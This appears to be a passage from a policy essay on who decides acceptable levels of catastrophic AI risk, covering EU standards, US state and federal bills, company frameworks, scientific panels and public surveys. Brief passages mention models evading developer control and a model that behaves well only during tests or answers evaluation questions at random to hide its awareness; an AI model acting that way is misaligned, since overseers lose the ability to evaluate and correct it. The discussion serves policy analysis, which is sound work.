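The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organizations, to write standards for the AI Act. A company that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the standard covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but a company that chooses another method has to prove that the method is good enough, so most companies will probably use the standards. Standards for general-purpose models could eventually take over the role of the Code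 of Practice.

Most of the work of writing standards involves technical questions, such as how to log errors or measure accuracy, which engineers understand better than legislators. But a risk management standard also has to address how much risk is acceptable. The international standard for medical devices requires each manufacturer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk and does not specify the level. If the AI standards follow that model, legislators will have left the decision to standards bodies, which will have left it to the companies.

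Many of the experts on these committees work for companies that can afford to send them. Consumer groups and trade unions may take part, but national standards bodies cast the votes. Until recently, people often had to pay to read a standard. In 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required free access to the toy safety standards at issue because they formed part of EU law.

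The Commission keeps some control, because it can refuse to recognize a standard and can write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment until as late as December 2027, largely because the AI standards were not ready. Public authorities had set the original date, but they depended on private committees to make it workable.

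### Fifty people, or a billion dollars

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, is more specific than the EU about harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

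Legislators made several value choices in that definition. If a model contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate incidents, none of them would count. Listing a billion dollars alongside 50 people also implies a rate of $20 million per person, whether they die or are badly hurt, though the legislators may not have intended it.

California's SB 53 sets the amount of harm, which is X in Koessler and colleagues' template, but describes Y, the added probability, only as "foreseeable and material". The law requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, "defining and assessing thresholds" for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Each company chooses its own thresholds and must follow its framework. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its framework, but a company that sets a lenient threshold and keeps to it complies with the law. SB 53 doesn't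 give any official the power to block a release.

This was deliberate. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill that would have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the dilemma that SB 53 was meant to ease. If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, people may get hurt. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and makes them disclose evidence about it, which legislators can use to write better rules later. That is a good reason to collect the evidence first, but evidence about incidents and safeguards won't show what Y should be, so California will still have to choose it or leave it to the companies.

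New York came close to leaving companies less of the choice. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. "Unreasonable" is vaguer than a company's list of dangerous abilities, but it would have let a court disagree with the company about how much risk was too much.

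Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would replace much of the text with California's. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lowers the harm threshold to more than 50 people but requires less of developers because it drops the ban on deployment. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The negotiations changed both the harm threshold and developers' duties within a few months, although nobody had learned anything new about how many people an AI system might kill. Illinois has since adopted a similar framework, according to Singer and colleagues.

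### A policy choice that looks like a measurement

The duties in these laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, while California defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone with the training records can work out whether a model exceeds the threshold, so the figure looks like a technical finding.

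Policymakers who set these thresholds were deciding how many developers to burden and how many dangerous models they were prepared to miss. The threshold of 10^26 operations became prominent in October 2023, when President Biden used it in an executive order. No known model had reached it, so the order imposed reporting duties mainly on future models. Two months later, the EU's negotiators chose a threshold ten times lower, which covered the largest models of the time. No experiment had shown that models become dangerous at either threshold.

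According to Anthropic, most of its 2026 models fell below the line set by California's SB 53, so the law requires no transparency report for them, however capable they are. Anthropic publishes detailed reports anyway, but a less open company that kept all its models below the line would not have to publish a framework with thresholds.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes more lenient over time because algorithms improve. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that algorithmic progress was 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later using about 1.3 × 10^25, which is well below California's threshold and slightly above Europe's.

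European officials have more ways to correct a mistake than California's do. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold. In California, a state department will recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

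Some lawmakers add financial tests. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covered any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It applied heavier duties, including a safety framework and a yearly audit, only to companies with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, said that tying coverage to spending would spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". This reason is openly political because it concerns who should bear the cost of regulation, not which models are dangerous.

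Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes a threshold of 10^25 operations plus either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. This proposal would cover a large company's model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which SB 53 does not. SB 53 would cover a start-up's 2 × 10^26 model, but the proposal would not if the start-up had little revenue and spent no more than $1 billion a year on research. The relative danger of the two models depends on what they can do, which neither SB 53 nor the proposal measures at the outset. Anthropic acknowledges that adding a capability threshold may make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

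### Four ways to stop a release

In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ from one another, and from a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated privately, in how much they would leave to companies.

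| Proposal | Who sets the safety standard | Who tests the models | What it takes to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised in November) | No binding federal standard | Independent organizations | A government order against a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | The government, when it decides what to approve | Independent organizations | Nothing, since a model can't come out without approval |
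| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies | A finding by the Commerce Secretary that the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | The draft itself, which specifies when the government may block a model | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom developers may pay | Proof in court of an imminent catastrophic risk |

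The last column matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose evaluators think there is a 5% chance that a model would enable a catastrophe, and nobody can make the estimate more precise. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to wait until officials were satisfied. Under Anthropic's draft, it could release the model unless the government persuaded a judge that a disaster was imminent. The estimate is the same, but the proposals put the burden of proof on opposite sides, so they reflect opposite views about whether a needless delay or a wrongful release is worse.

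Politico obtained Anthropic's draft bill in October. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government act only on a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define what a company must plan for, not to limit when the government may act.

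It is hard to show that a slow danger is "imminent". A judge could accept the top of Anthropic's August range for a novel biological weapon, a 1 in 50 chance per decade, and still find that nothing was imminent. In the benzene case, regulators had to show only a "significant" risk, and workers still waited nine years for the stricter limit.

Anthropic had presented a wider range of options in June. Its *Advanced AI Framework* would let an agency respond when a company's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The agency might impose remedies itself or have to go to court, with faster procedures for imminent dangers. Another option would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. It could act only on specified violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding that the risk was significant, so the developer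 or the evaluator would decide whether the risk was significant.

A serious argument for such limits is that a government that can block any model it dislikes might punish a company for its politics or favor a competitor. Under the framework, officials should therefore hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers should have a quick way to challenge decisions in court. British car manufacturers made much the same argument against giving a minister discretion over individual vehicles. This argument justifies publishing rules in advance and letting judges review decisions, but it doesn't show why the rule should require an imminent danger.

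The draft's rules for evaluators were also looser than some of Anthropic's earlier suggestions. In June, Anthropic had discussed pooled funding and randomly assigning highly rated evaluators, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. The draft let companies pay their evaluators directly, provided that payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results". An evaluator paid this way might still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

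Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood, and arguably would have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill contained "sensible policies". The Next Web reported in October that the draft would also have overridden some state laws, and that Anthropic later said it would rewrite that wording. None of the three proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws.

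In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from her office, Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, complained that "the companies write their own rules" now. Her bill would take the most choice away from them. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests models, limit how fast a company's models may improve. According to the bill's text as quoted by Hashim and colleagues, the office could require companies to "specify" and "adhere to" bounds on the rate of improvement. If companies specify the bounds, they may still propose the first number, as they do under the European code, but officials would have more power to demand a lower one.

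### A hazard scale set by government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy proposal from November 2026, states the objection to company-written thresholds most plainly. It says companies are "deciding for themselves which models are dangerous" and how much protection is enough, too often with profit in mind. The proposal names no author, so readers can't weigh its author's interests as they could those of the insurers and manufacturers in the driverless-car consultation.

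The proposal would have federal science, defense, intelligence and health agencies create a common scale of AI hazards within six months. Each level would require specific safeguards, and federal examiners would work inside the companies to check those safeguards, as bank examiners do. The proposal models the scale on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities, which depend on how far an accident's effects could reach, and on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for germs.

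A common scale would stop two developers from defining the danger of the same weapon differently. It would also make it harder for a company to redefine a threshold as its models approach it. But the comparison with germs is imperfect, because a laboratory can look up how a known virus spreads and whether a treatment exists, while a model's abilities can change when someone gives it better tools. The proposal also calls for testing the scale against real incidents, and there have been few at the most dangerous end.

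The scale would also shift the judgment from company experts to government experts. This is an improvement, because government experts have no product to sell and work for officials whom Congress can question. But ranking dangers by hazard level does not settle which of them the public should accept. The agencies would choose the safeguards for each level, and they would also have to decide how much risk may remain unless Congress told them.

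### When companies set standards together

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a safety standards body without government oversight, and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. CNN reported in September that the body would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

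Federal law requires most American stockbrokers to join FINRA, a private organization that regulates them and charges them fees. A public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. FINRA is often cited as proof that an industry can police itself with more expertise than a government agency, but an AI industry body without government oversight would lack these features. It could still usefully agree on tests and help with the problem that no developer wants to be cautious alone. But a company that disliked a result could leave, and people outside the industry would have no one to appeal to if the members agreed on a lenient standard.

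Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone "can't change companies' behavior." She wanted a clear division of responsibilities and a requirement that companies fix the faults testers find.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI went further in one respect by calling for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan in which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each threshold before building anything more capable. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model reaches a threshold. It did not say where the first threshold should be or what evidence would be enough to pass the monitoring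 check.

A company that proposes rules for its competitors has a good reason to leave the level open, because any figure it named would look chosen to suit its own models. The proposal's more serious omission is who would choose the level or judge the evidence. OpenAI offered a partial answer in its 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, where it said that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds" for AI systems, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to design such a process. By 2025, in *AI progress and recommendations*, it was asking frontier labs to agree on shared safety principles. The two ideas are compatible, but the companies can agree on principles much sooner, and may have settled the bounds among themselves by the time a democratic process exists.

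### The case for leaving it to the companies

Companies know their own models best and see problems in them before outsiders do. They also employ many of the people who could judge a safety argument, and governments have trouble competing for those people. Even among contributors to the Carnegie report on California's law, one author has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

Companies can also act faster. Anthropic has revised its policy repeatedly, while the EU's compute threshold is still the figure negotiators chose in 2023. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the act's biggest problem. If a legislature had written one of Anthropic's early thresholds into law, developers might now be spending time on tests their models have long outgrown. A company can adapt its thresholds to a model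 that legislators did not foresee.

These are strong reasons to let companies design tests and safeguards, but weaker reasons to let them set the acceptable level of risk. Knowing how a model works doesn't give anyone special insight into how much danger other people should accept, and a company that can revise a threshold quickly can also loosen it before a release. The people exposed to a catastrophe have no vote in the company's decisions, and many of them are not its customers.

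A legislature could decide how much risk is acceptable without writing any tests itself. It could add to California's definition a maximum yearly probability of a 50-death incident, and leave each developer to show how it stays below that limit. Estimates of such rare events are so uncertain that companies would keep arguing over whether they had met the limit. If that proved unworkable, the legislature could instead name an official who must approve each release and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Britain chose a similar approach for driverless cars, and the MONITOR Act would move in that direction. Companies would still supply most of the evidence in either case, but they would have to convince someone else that the risk was low enough.

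## What do scientific advisers claim the authority to settle?

Governments that want to decide for themselves how much AI risk is acceptable usually turn to scientists for help. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described several roles scientists can take. A science arbiter only answers factual questions, much as METR did when it checked whether Anthropic's evidence supported its verdict. An issue advocate narrows the choice by arguing for one course of action, while an honest broker expands it by setting out the options, including some that officials may not have considered. Pielke considered every role legitimate, but objected to advocates who present their preferences as science.

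### Informing without prescribing

After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, governments commissioned a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. They state that the report "does not make specific policy recommendations".

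In the chapter on risk management, they ask, "what is the acceptable level of risk?" They answer that some companies have begun writing down criteria for accepting risk, that thresholds are hard to set for risks that affect society widely, and that there is no established way to check a developer's decision before release. They then list precautions without ever suggesting a level, which keeps them within their mandate on the question where it would have been easiest to exceed it.

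Some readers find recommendations in the report anyway. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, describes the report as calling for stronger critical infrastructure and new tools to detect AI-generated content.

Bengio and colleagues come close to honest brokering on precautions, since they describe many and leave the choice open. On acceptable risk they act more like arbiters, declining to recommend a level but not widening the options. An honest broker might have set out three possible limits, with a rough estimate of how many releases each would delay and how much harm it would prevent. The evidence may be too thin for such estimates, but without them officials learn that they have a choice to make and learn very little about the alternatives.

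In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and UN News (2026) describes their role as "scientific rather than regulatory". In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026), the members commit to being "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

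The panel keeps to this less strictly. Its passage on AI agents ends by saying that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting need to change so that people "do not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". This amounts to a risk threshold that specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely. Read literally, it forbids any system with any chance of causing a catastrophe, a test that large dams and nuclear power stations would also fail. The panel probably didn't mean it so strictly. But the evidence in the passage is about how agents behave and how poorly people can oversee them, and it could not show that a small chance of disaster is never worth taking.

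At the launch, panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, said that the risks "are too high" (both quoted in United Nations, 2026). Ressa's statement goes beyond describing what science knows, because a risk can be too high only in relation to what someone is willing to accept. She may well be right, but the panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the danger of AI-assisted pandemics, so on that danger at least, her judgment must rest on something besides the panel's findings.

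The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, separated the science from the decisions more clearly. UN News reported him as saying "The science is here" and "what we do with it is now up to all of us". He then advised governments not to wait.

### Where does a 25-point limit come from?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), a team at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* to help the companies and their regulators. They define intolerable risks as risks of severe harm to public safety and human rights, among other things. Their definition also includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms", and no measurement can show which alterations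 are unwelcome.

Their main principle is to leave a margin of safety, because estimates of the risk are so uncertain. Some thresholds should ignore a model's safeguards, since users can get around nearly all of them. Evaluators should compare a model with what people could do without it. They shouldn't compare it only with rival models, because the accepted risk would then rise with each release. The team also distinguishes "minimal" increases in risk from "substantial" ones. If every detectable increase counted as intolerable, developers would have a reason not to look for small ones. The team wants "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, which is a judgment that missing a danger is worse than a needless delay.

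For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Raman and colleagues turn these principles into numbers. They recommend experiments in which some volunteers plan a mock attack using only the internet, while others also use the model. Experts then rate the plans. They consider the risk intolerable if the model raises the attackers' probability of success at any stage of an attack, or the accuracy or completeness of their plan, by at least 25 percentage points. If evaluators instead compare novices with experts, the risk is intolerable when the model helps novices close at least half the gap, provided that they gain at least 10 points.

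The team justifies 25 points mainly by placing it between "detectable" and "severe" on a scale. In a footnote, it adds that this is roughly equivalent to Anthropic's "yellow line" at the time, a 25-point gain in accuracy. The team therefore used a developer's number as a reference point, even though it wanted outsiders to help set the limits. It could hardly have started from estimates of how often attacks occur, because these are heavily disputed. One study cited in the recommendations estimated that accidental laboratory releases would cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, and critics contested the assumptions behind even that wide range.

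Suppose an attack has four stages, and attackers using only the internet have a 50% chance of completing each one. If a model raises each chance to 70%, the chance of completing all four rises from about 6% (0.5⁴) to 24% (0.7⁴). The limit would allow this, because each stage improves by 20 points and the whole attack by 18, both less than 25. If one group tried every year, people could expect a successful attack about every four years instead of every 16. I suspect most people would call that intolerable, whatever the margin of safety was meant to achieve.

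Raman and colleagues write that "intolerable risks are absolute" and that no benefit could justify neglecting reasonable efforts to avoid them. This nearly follows from the meaning of "intolerable". Deciding which risks are intolerable is harder, and benefits matter to that decision too. A limit of one point would catch the model in the example, but it might also catch models that help many more researchers than attackers.

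The team's threshold for deception rests more on evidence. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during tests. The team would treat such a model as an intolerable risk if it identified its situation correctly at least 60% of the time, unless there were strong evidence that it was aligned. Guessing would give 50%, which is a natural starting point for the scale, but someone still has to choose how far above it to set the threshold. The team has little confidence in the 60% figure, because a deceptive model could deliberately answer these questions at random.

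The list of intolerable risks also changed during consultation. A November 2024 draft covered only the malicious use of dangerous capabilities. Three months later, after a workshop with people from industry, universities, government and civil society, the list included wider harms such as large-scale discrimination and the loss of livelihoods. Asking more people is better suited to deciding which harms matter than to discovering facts about AI.

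Raman and colleagues are open about most of this. They call the weapons limits illustrative, and they want governments to establish how much harm society accepts and developers to prove that they stay below it. They note that infrastructure damage that a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic elsewhere. In an example about misinformation, they leave the permitted increase as "x%" for someone else to fill in. The blank is more consistent than the 25-point limit with their view that governments should decide, but a regulator can learn more from a specific number, which it can examine and reject.

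### Who is an expert on red lines?

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, Ressa announced a public appeal for limits that AI must never cross (Global Call for AI Red Lines press release, 2025). More than 200 prominent people had signed it, including ten Nobel laureates as well as scientists from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI (The Star, *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN*, 2025). They wanted governments to have the limits in place by the end of 2026.

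The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* makes some claims that fall within AI researchers' expertise, warning that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities and that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively. It also warns of engineered pandemics and mass unemployment, about which epidemiologists and economists know more. It asks governments to prevent "unacceptable" risks, but scientific expertise gives no one the authority to decide which risks are unacceptable. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories, along with the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the actor Stephen Fry. Hinton's signature is much stronger evidence than Fry's of what AI may soon be able to do, but his opinion on which risks people should accept carries no more authority than that of Fry, Harari or any other citizen.

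eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* describes a suggested path in which nations draft the red lines and scientists publish standards for verifying them. The appeal's signatories therefore seem to claim more authority to say that limits are needed than to say where they belong. But even an absolute ban needs a threshold. Raman and colleagues point out that if self-replication is a red line, the threshold has to come several levels earlier to leave a margin of safety. Someone must then decide which early signs are enough to stop a model.

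Bengio signed the appeal too, so both co-chairs of the UN panel have been advocates. Pielke's scheme allows a person to take different roles at different times, and dozens of other people shaped each report. But a government that dislikes the appeal now has an excuse to dismiss the assessments. Oweke argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel can give governments a shared basis for policy only if it balances independence, expertise and political legitimacy.

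### Is AI too new for a numerical limit?

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, invited experts from nuclear power and aviation to discuss thresholds with people from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and several other groups. The organizers' account uses the same example that Koessler and colleagues had cited, the numerical limit from American aviation.

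Participants saw two obstacles to setting such a limit for AI. The most advanced systems are new by definition and keep changing, so there are few past incidents to learn from. They are also general-purpose, which makes it hard to list the ways they could cause harm. Others objected that the nuclear industry was still new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

The objection answers the argument from novelty well. A lack of incidents makes it hard to tell whether a system meets a limit, and reactor engineers had the same trouble checking their estimates. But people can say how much risk they would tolerate before anyone can measure it. The argument from generality is stronger. A reactor has one purpose, and engineers can trace how its parts might fail, whereas an AI model's risk also depends on what millions of users try to do with it. That is a reason to be modest about any estimate,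 and perhaps to begin with limits for particular harms.

The participants acknowledged that thresholds are "laden with value judgements" and that a bias toward numbers can hide those judgements when the threshold is a probability. They also warned against groupthink. Developers' frameworks mostly focus on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI, but people with other expertise or values might prioritize different dangers.

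### What neutral advisers still choose

This warning also applies to advisers who recommend nothing, because they still choose which risks to study. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 report to risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities", while the previous edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. They explained that uncertainty is greatest at the frontier and that the UN panel would consider the broader concerns. The General Assembly made part of the choice for the UN panel by excluding military AI, so the panel's report leaves out autonomous weapons, which some governments may consider the most urgent danger.

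Advisers also choose how to describe uncertainty. Both reports mention an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Bengio and colleagues describe two possible mistakes, acting too early and acting too late, as the Carnegie report on California's law did. The UN panel's summary mentions only that the evidence may come too late. Readers who know of only one mistake are likely to worry more about that one.

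Even an accurate statement can favor one side. Bengio's remark that science cannot guarantee safety is true, but scientists could also truthfully say that they cannot yet tell how much AI adds to the danger of a deliberate pandemic. The first suggests that developers should have to prove their systems safe, and the second could support waiting for proof of harm. Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities and leave the decision to others would help, but an adviser would still have to choose which probabilities to report.

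The objection shows that advisers cannot be perfectly neutral, but they can still differ from advocates. Choosing to study biological weapons doesn't determine how much added risk to allow, whereas setting a 25-point limit does. Advisers can also disclose their choices, as both groups did when they explained the limits of their scope. Phrases like "not policy-prescriptive" are boundary work, which is more credible when readers can see what falls on each side of the boundary.

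Advisers' restraint becomes a problem if no one else decides how much risk is acceptable. Until a government chooses a level, the companies' own tolerances remain in force, even though the scientists never endorsed them.

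## Can the public be asked how much risk it accepts?

If setting a threshold is a value choice, one way to make it is to ask the people who will live with the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that setting thresholds could include public consultation. The answers are useful only if they stay fairly stable when the wording changes, and if the authority hasn't already decided the matter. Research on driverless cars had problems with both conditions, and in the few surveys about AI catastrophes, answers change a lot with the wording.

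### Six workshops on "careful and competent"

The Automated Vehicles Act had already made "careful and competent" the minimum standard when the Department for Transport asked people what they thought of the phrase. The department hired DG Cities and two other firms to hold six workshops, and its *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes the results. Eighty-four people took part in Leicester, Stirling and the countryside around Acle in Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers in each place.

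Participants watched a video about automated vehicles, questioned an expert and discussed figures for deaths and serious injuries on the roads. They then sorted cards describing driving situations and kinds of evidence. The organizers also showed them a graph of driving quality that ran from dangerous driving to careful and competent driving, which was placed above the average driver. Before and after the workshops, participants answered survey questions, including whether "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for these vehicles.

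| Answer | Before (87 people) | After (84 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

Most of the change came from people who had been unsure. The researchers concluded that participants accepted the benchmark only once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's standard. That fits what people said in the sessions, but the surveys can't isolate the effect of the graph, because participants had also met an expert and seen the casualty figures between surveys.

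Without an explanation, people read the phrase "careful and competent" in very different ways. One participant thought it described half of all drivers, while others wanted it to mean the top 5%. Most of the drivers believed that most people on British roads met the standard, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester thought so.

The explanation therefore matters, and it may not match the law. Criminal courts treat the phrase more like a pass mark than the "golden standard" participants saw on the graph. The researchers recommended criteria stating that the phrase means only the standard of the very best drivers. Regulators can fairly cite the 72.6% if they adopt that meaning, but if they apply the pass mark, most participants will have approved a stricter standard than the one they get.

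Participants described good driving mainly as behavior, such as anticipating hazards, leaving cyclists enough room and staying calm. They seldom mentioned casualty rates, which few knew. Seeing the figures mostly reinforced what they already thought. People who considered most drivers careful and competent found the number of deaths and serious injuries proportionate to the amount of driving, while people who didn't found it high. A few changed their minds, including a rural non-driver who connected the figures with the frequent crashes on the local main road.

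The researchers recommended that the safety principles describe behavior and treat fewer casualties as a result of that behavior, which is broadly what the department's draft does. But participants still wanted numbers as a check. Asked to pick the evidence they would trust most, 35 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world crash data and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. They also rejected letting manufacturers mark "their own homework".

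The session plan had no activity about the delay that ministers expected from a stricter standard, so the workshops don't show how long participants would have waited for a safer car.

### How much safer than a human driver?

DG Cities had earlier analyzed 2,500 responses to a national survey. Carey (2022) reported that 30% of respondents believed self-driving vehicles would be safer than traditional ones, 44% disagreed, and 55% would not have felt comfortable using one. People who took part in the company's trials were more positive. According to DG Cities' *Is the public ready for self-driving cars?*, the share who called the vehicles safe rose from 68.3% to 83.6%. People who join a trial probably like the technology more than most, and DG Cities has an interest in showing that trials work, but the rise resembles the one in the workshops.

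These questions were about how safe people expect the cars to be, but Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, tried to measure how safe people require them to be. They gave 499 people in Tianjin, China, a rate of road deaths per kilometer driven or per head of population, for either human-driven or self-driving cars. Respondents could answer "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept", according to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018).

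The team fitted a curve for each type of car, relating the death rate to the share of people who accepted it. It then compared the death rates at which the two types were equally acceptable, and found that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe. Four times as safe means 75% fewer deaths, which is the reduction the highway engineers had asked the Law Commissions for. In the same study, however, half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one. The two figures differ at least twentyfold because "acceptable" can mean either that people would put up with a risk or that they would be content with it. British safety regulators make a similar distinction between "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable" risks.

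In the interview *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the team called its results "not conclusive" because they came from a single survey. Participants in later experiments in China and South Korea also wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Even when both types were equally safe, people were less willing to accept the risk from self-driving cars, and lower trust accounted for the difference.

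If trust explains the demand, the demand may fall as people get used to the cars, even if neither the risk nor anyone's values change. Some workshop participants expected to want much less proof once the vehicles had arrived than they did beforehand, and compared this with how they now trust airplanes. A fourfold requirement might therefore be a reasonable guide to what the public will tolerate at first, but it is a poor basis for a permanent limit.

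### What chance of an AI catastrophe would people accept?

Many pollsters have asked people whether AI frightens them. Very few have asked what probability of catastrophe they would accept, and no citizens' panel appears to have set one. The clearest exception is a 2025 survey of 933 Australians by the University of Queensland. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes the tradeoffs that respondents considered, though not the exact wording:

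- 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.
- Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

The second answer can be used in the cost-of-error calculation. Someone who supports the delay gives up ten years of advanced AI to remove 4.5 percentage points of risk. If they judge by expected loss, they must consider a catastrophe at least 222 times as bad as one year of delay (10 ÷ 0.045). A regulator could use that ratio if it stayed about the same when the numbers in the question changed.

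There is some reason to doubt that it would. Noetel puts the chance of dying on a commercial flight at one in 30 million, so a 1% chance of catastrophe is 300,000 times as high. Yet if everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of respondents expected aviation-level safety and still did not refuse the 1% gamble. The aviation question named a familiar standard and no trade-off, while the other question included large benefits. Most people probably also have no figure in mind when they think of airline safety.

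The survey covers only one country, and Noetel, who helped to run it, uses it to argue for regulation. Even so, it points to a large gap between the risk the public accepts and the risk AI company leaders estimate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that these leaders have put the chance of an existential disaster at about 10–25% in interviews. Half of the Australians surveyed refused a risk no more than a tenth as high, even with the benefits spelled out. Different wording could change that share considerably and still leave public tolerance far below the leaders' estimates.

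*The Economics of p(doom)* instead calculates the highest probability of disaster that a benevolent social planner would tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth. This avoids the quirks of survey answers, but the economists have to decide what the planner values, so the method is open to the same objection as other formal analysis.

Other surveys ask about AI risk but not how much of it people would accept. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents used a slider from 0% to 100%, in steps of 1%, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand had to choose either 0% or 1%, which is ten times too high. Respondents also chose whether to accelerate AI progress, maintain its pace, slow it down or pause it indefinitely, but nothing connected the two answers, so someone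 who wanted to slow down might have been reacting to a 2% risk or a 60% one.

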